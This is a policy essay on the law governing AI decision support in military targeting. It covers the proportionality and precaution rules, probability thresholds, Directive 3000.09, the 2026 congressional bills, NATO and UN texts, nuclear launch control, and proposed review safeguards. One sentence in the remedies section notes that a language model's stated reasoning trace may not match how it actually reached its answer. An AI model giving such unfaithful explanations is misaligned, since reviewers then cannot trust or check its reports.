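The fullest statement of the rules is a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept many of its rules as binding custom.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon that will harm civilians less, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A similar presumption protects buildings that normally have a civilian use, such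 as schools.

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality. This order matters when software supplies a casualty estimate. Suppose the software estimates that a strike on a depot would kill four civilians, and a commander judges that this would not be excessive. The commander must still wait until evening if doing so would reduce the estimate to zero without losing the target.

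Whether intent matters in law depends on the target and the setting. An enemy soldier in a war is generally a lawful target whatever he is planning, but a civilian may be targeted only because of what he is doing. In peacetime, a warship may fire only in self-defence. American rules of engagement allow this in response to a hostile act or to "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent use of force. An aircraft might be 95 percent likely to belong to a rival's air force but only 5 percent likely to attack in the next three minutes. The first figure would matter most in a war and the second in peacetime, but a display could label the aircraft "hostile" on the basis of either.

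In an ICRC example of the output that developers hope for, a system gives 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends an artillery strike. The output has only one number for three claims: that the vehicle is a tank, that it is the enemy's, and that it poses a threat. If the 85 percent is only the probability that the vehicle is a tank, and nine in ten tanks in the area are the enemy's, the chance that it is an enemy tank is about 77 percent. The output would still provide no evidence about whether it poses a threat.

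### Whether a probability can settle doubt

No treaty sets a percentage for how sure an attacker must be that a target is military. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, whose forces had besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it stated that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A cut-off of 80 or 90 percent in a targeting program is therefore an internal rule with no legal standing of its own.

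There is still a reasonable case for using numbers. Officers could interpret "substantial doubt" as differently as Sherman Kent's colleagues interpreted "serious possibility", and stated figures would at least show which officers were accepting greater risks to civilians.

A probability estimate can't replace the legal test, partly because it doesn't show what else the attacker could have checked. Suppose two crews each have an aircraft rated 90 percent likely to attack. One has called the pilot, looked up scheduled flights and run out of time. The other has done neither and has two minutes left. Only the first crew has taken the feasible precautions. The ICRC similarly considers relying on a single system's output unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources.

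The threshold formula can't supply a legal cut-off either, because it trades one side's deaths against the other's. In the earlier example, firing on an airliner would kill 180 people and missing an attack would kill 20 sailors. A commander who gave each sailor ten times the weight of a passenger would fire once the probability of an attack passed 47 percent, even though the aircraft could still be more likely harmless than not. The law lets commanders weigh military advantage against harm to bystanders, but only after they have identified a lawful target.

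A probability threshold is easier to defend as a minimum requirement for firing than as a sufficient one. A navy could forbid its crews to fire when the estimated probability is below 90 percent, except in an emergency, because a low estimate is good evidence of doubt. It could still require every feasible check above that level, since a high estimate can't show that anyone has done enough to resolve the doubt.

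Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, relates decision support to the "reasonable commander", the hypothetical officer whose judgement sets the legal standard for proportionality. Widespread use of such software could change that standard. If nearly every commander follows the software's rating, following it may come to look reasonable, and a court would find it harder to fault an officer who relied on it without checking further.

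### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define those levels or require a person to approve every attack. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

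In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this omission to the assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact, which they consider mistaken because such software narrows the options before a person sees them.

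The gap is probably only partial. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that identify, cue or prioritise targets for an operator. A threat rating built into a ship's combat system might therefore fall under the directive, while the same calculation in a separate platform such as Maven would not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would remove that difference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly want military lawyers to examine decision support as a "means or method of warfare", the category that the 1977 protocol requires its parties to review before use.

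Sorting systems by risk would answer most of the objection that nearly any software can influence an attack, even a weather forecasting program. A forecasting program could go through ordinary testing, while one that classifies a person as hostile would need a much stricter review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current systems, in which a person initiates actions, and future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On the ten-level scale of automation, that would be a move from level 5, where nothing happens without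 approval, to level 6 or higher. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could close the gap in the directive through the 2027 defence authorisation bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to write policy for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. An intent estimator on a warship would fit that description. But the House version leaves most of the policy's content to the Pentagon.

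The Senate committee's version is more detailed. It would require realistic testing, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The definition of that phrase, quoted in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), includes being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force, to ensure legal compliance, and to understand the operational context.

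Much of that definition fits weapons better than systems that only give advice. An officer can stop a drone in flight, but a program that wrongly rates an airliner as hostile has used no force for the officer to terminate. The officer needs a way to discover the error. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills settles how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, or addresses the risks AI introduces before the final decision to attack.

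Neither version was law in early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate had not taken up its own. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish a compromise, and the new Democratic majorities would then start again. According to LawAI, last year's defence act, which is in force, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The framework could improve the software without giving its users more time or information.

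### NATO and United Nations texts

International texts cover more kinds of software but require less. In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for military AI, which apply to decision support as well as weapons: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch a system off, and traceability would help someone work out how a system produced a bad recommendation. The principles don't specify how long a review should take or what error rate is acceptable.

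Dozens of states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for training that lets personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not binding, and no inspectors check compliance.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. The ICRC told the UN in response that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons focus more narrowly on lethal autonomous weapons, so they largely do not address software that leaves the order to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two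 technologies and recommends policy for both.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments agree most readily on human control of nuclear launch. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments that other states cannot easily verify.

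The Senate committee's bill would write part of this into American law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues for a similar ban on the ground that some decisions must stay with people regardless of the merits of AI. That argument doesn't depend on machines being less accurate than people, so better software would not weaken it.

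A ban on machine launches would have made no difference in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because people already controlled the launch decision and the danger came from the information they received. The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment covers warning systems, but it can't mean keeping computers out of them, since nobody can watch for missiles without computers. A more useful rule would require a second kind of sensor to support a warning before it is presented to a president as a probable attack. According to Liang, the Senate committee also left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

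### Whether a person's approval is enough

The Pentagon holds that human approval already provides the necessary safeguard. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI tools help leaders decide faster while people remain responsible for decisions on force. The best argument for this position is that commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify themselves. A captain doesn't inspect the radar before believing the radar operator, and the law requires commanders to decide reasonably but doesn't require them to investigate personally. An officer who may face a court martial also has a strong reason to be careful.

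Critics reply that responsibility motivates an officer to find errors but doesn't provide a way to find them. A captain can ask an operator how sure he is and why. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. The ICRC warns that one program may merge several steps that people used to review separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result.

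Replacing a chain of specialists with software and one person at the end could let many more errors through. Suppose five specialists each have a 30 percent chance of noticing a given error. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 83 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single person. Human chains rarely work that well, because specialists share assumptions and repeat one another's mistakes, as the Vincennes's crew did. Even so, software that replaces the chain needs another source of independent checks.

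A second criticism is that human approval becomes a formality when decisions are made quickly. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn June 2026 declaration that the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people can't easily verify such recommendations independently under time pressure. Strike totals don't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The military could settle the question by publishing its review times, which would reveal little about the targets.

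Human checks can fail for reasons other than speed. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting on the strike on the school in Minab says that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. Nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon has not published a completed investigation. If the reporting is right, somebody had the necessary information but the warnings did not stop the attack, and slower software would not have fixed that problem.

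Nadibaidze and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, study how people and machines interact throughout a decision. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as distributed between people and machines, in many places and across networked systems. On that view, a rule about final human approval covers only one of the points at which software shapes the choice. The objection is that distributed agency could let each person blame the network. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would address this by naming one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement that uses AI to generate targets. That person would also need the power to stop the engagement, because otherwise the rule would mainly serve to identify whom to punish afterward.

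### Whether to ban some uses or improve the software

Some critics want to prohibit particular uses instead of supervising them. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use", but Liang reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Slotkin's bill would have Congress set similar limits. These proposals mostly concern the final stage of acting on a decision, so intent estimation would remain legal under them.

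Bans also have exceptions. Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for autonomous weapons if, among other conditions, their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. An overall error rate is a poor test because it combines false alarms and misses. Off the quiet coast, where 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, software that classified every aircraft as harmless would have an error rate of only 0.1 percent but would miss every attack. The waiver would need separate limits for each kind of error. Gillibrand's bill relies on senior approval for high-consequence uses, and a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft objects that this approval could come from an under secretary who strongly favours military AI.

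The main argument against bans is that they can also lead to deaths. A crew with thirty tracks on its screen needs some way to decide which to examine first, and without the software it could miss an attack. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that oversight is necessary but that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves. A narrower ban would address much of this concern. The navy could let crews use the software to decide which tracks to examine first but forbid anyone to fire on the basis of an intent score alone.

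Others argue that well-designed support could make attacks more lawful. The ICRC accepts that such support may help avoid or reduce civilian harm, and the law requires attackers to use the information reasonably available to them. If a program could reliably detect a school that an analyst had missed, leaving it switched off might be a failure to take a feasible precaution. Another article at Just Security criticises military investment for favouring speed and lethality over software that would protect civilians.

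In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023) critically examine such promised benefits, including the effect of a faster tempo on civilians. Time saved by software helps civilians only if commanders use some of it for checking, and they may use it for more attacks instead. The ICRC notes that American military guidance recognises "tactical patience", the opposite of a faster tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

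The case for command-support software is strongest where it is used to look for reasons not to attack. If it wrongly warns that an aircraft may be an airliner, the crew loses some seconds on a radio call, although those seconds could matter in a real attack. Under the legal presumption, one credible sign of civilian status can also be enough to create doubt, so the warning can be useful without being very accurate.

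However, crews could misread the absence of a warning as permission to attack. Suppose the tool gives a warning for 70 percent of harmless aircraft and 5 percent of hostile ones, and an aircraft is equally likely to be harmless or hostile. If no warning appears, there is still a 24 percent chance that the aircraft is harmless. Designers could reduce the risk by displaying "no evidence found" instead of "clear".

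CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* takes a middle position. It accepts that these systems can help commanders who must integrate a great deal of information quickly, and recommends precautions that commanders can apply themselves. Commanders can adopt these without waiting for Congress. But a commander under pressure to act faster also has the most reason to relax them, so outside rules are still worth having.

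### Proposed remedies

A meaningful check needs time, information, skill and authority. The main proposals each help with some of these:

| Remedy | Condition it mainly serves | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the software may do | Time and skill | People do the excluded tasks by hand |
| Testing before use | Information | Delays adoption, but not individual decisions |
| Recorded reasons | Information and authority | Seconds or minutes per decision |
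| Minimum review time | Time | The full minimum for each target |
| Training on wrong outputs | Skill | Hours away from other work |
| Audit of outcomes | Information, for later decisions | None before an attack |

Limits on a system's scope work best when they are based on what reviewers can check. Reviewers can check a vehicle's label against a photograph but have no such check for intent, so a force could let software find vehicles and leave judgements of intent to people. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024), by an ICRC lawyer and a Geneva Academy researcher, proposes constraints on both design and use to preserve human legal judgement. On a warship, leaving judgements of intent to people would be a serious disadvantage during a large attack, when the crew has only seconds to assess each track.

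Testing can show reviewers when to distrust a system's output. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. Those figures are old, but accuracy under a specific condition is more useful to an operator than an average, because the operator can tell when it is snowing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which would also reveal false alarms that go unnoticed in exercises made up mostly of enemies. The Senate committee would assign operational testing to a Pentagon office whose proposed budget is two-thirds smaller than before, as Liang notes.

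Recorded reasons are most valuable when officers give them before seeing the software's answer. A sentence such as "climbing, in the air lane, probably civilian" takes perhaps fifteen seconds, and a ship could record it by voice. Recording it first preserves an independent judgement and makes a later refusal easier to defend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable traces of their own reasoning. These traces help only if they match how the system reached its answer, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't.

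A minimum review time would be feasible in planned campaigns. Half an hour for each of the 2,000 targets struck in 96 hours would take 1,000 hours, which 21 analysts on 12-hour shifts could complete in the same four days. The rule can't apply to a ship's crew with three minutes to decide, or to a target that is about to move, so it would need exceptions, and commanders might use them too often. ARI, an American campaign group, and its allies have asked Congress to require "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The information requirement is necessary because an analyst could spend the full half hour looking at the same unsupported score.

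**Training on wrong outputs** is meant to keep analysts alert to rare errors. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who reviews 50 a day sees one error every 20 working days and may stop looking. Supervisors could insert one fake for every 50 real recommendations, which would show the analyst one fake a day and add about 2 percent to the work. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Armed forces would have to remove every fake before it reached anyone who could fire, so ships should use the method only in simulators. The Senate committee's bill would require training in how to question and override AI, but Just Security notes that the proposals do not describe what effective training involves. Another bill, by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether people lose their skills as they come to depend on AI.

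An audit of outcomes would be more informative than accident inquiries if it included errors that people caught in time. The Senate committee's record of near misses could supply those. But Just Security finds that most of the bills concentrate on technical failures, and few require reports on civilian harm or overreliance. Suppose a program works as designed and rates an airliner at 79 percent, and an officer approves an attack without making a feasible radio call. A log of technical failures could omit the case because the software did not malfunction. The audit would have to record what the officer knew, what the officer could still have checked, and who had the power to wait.
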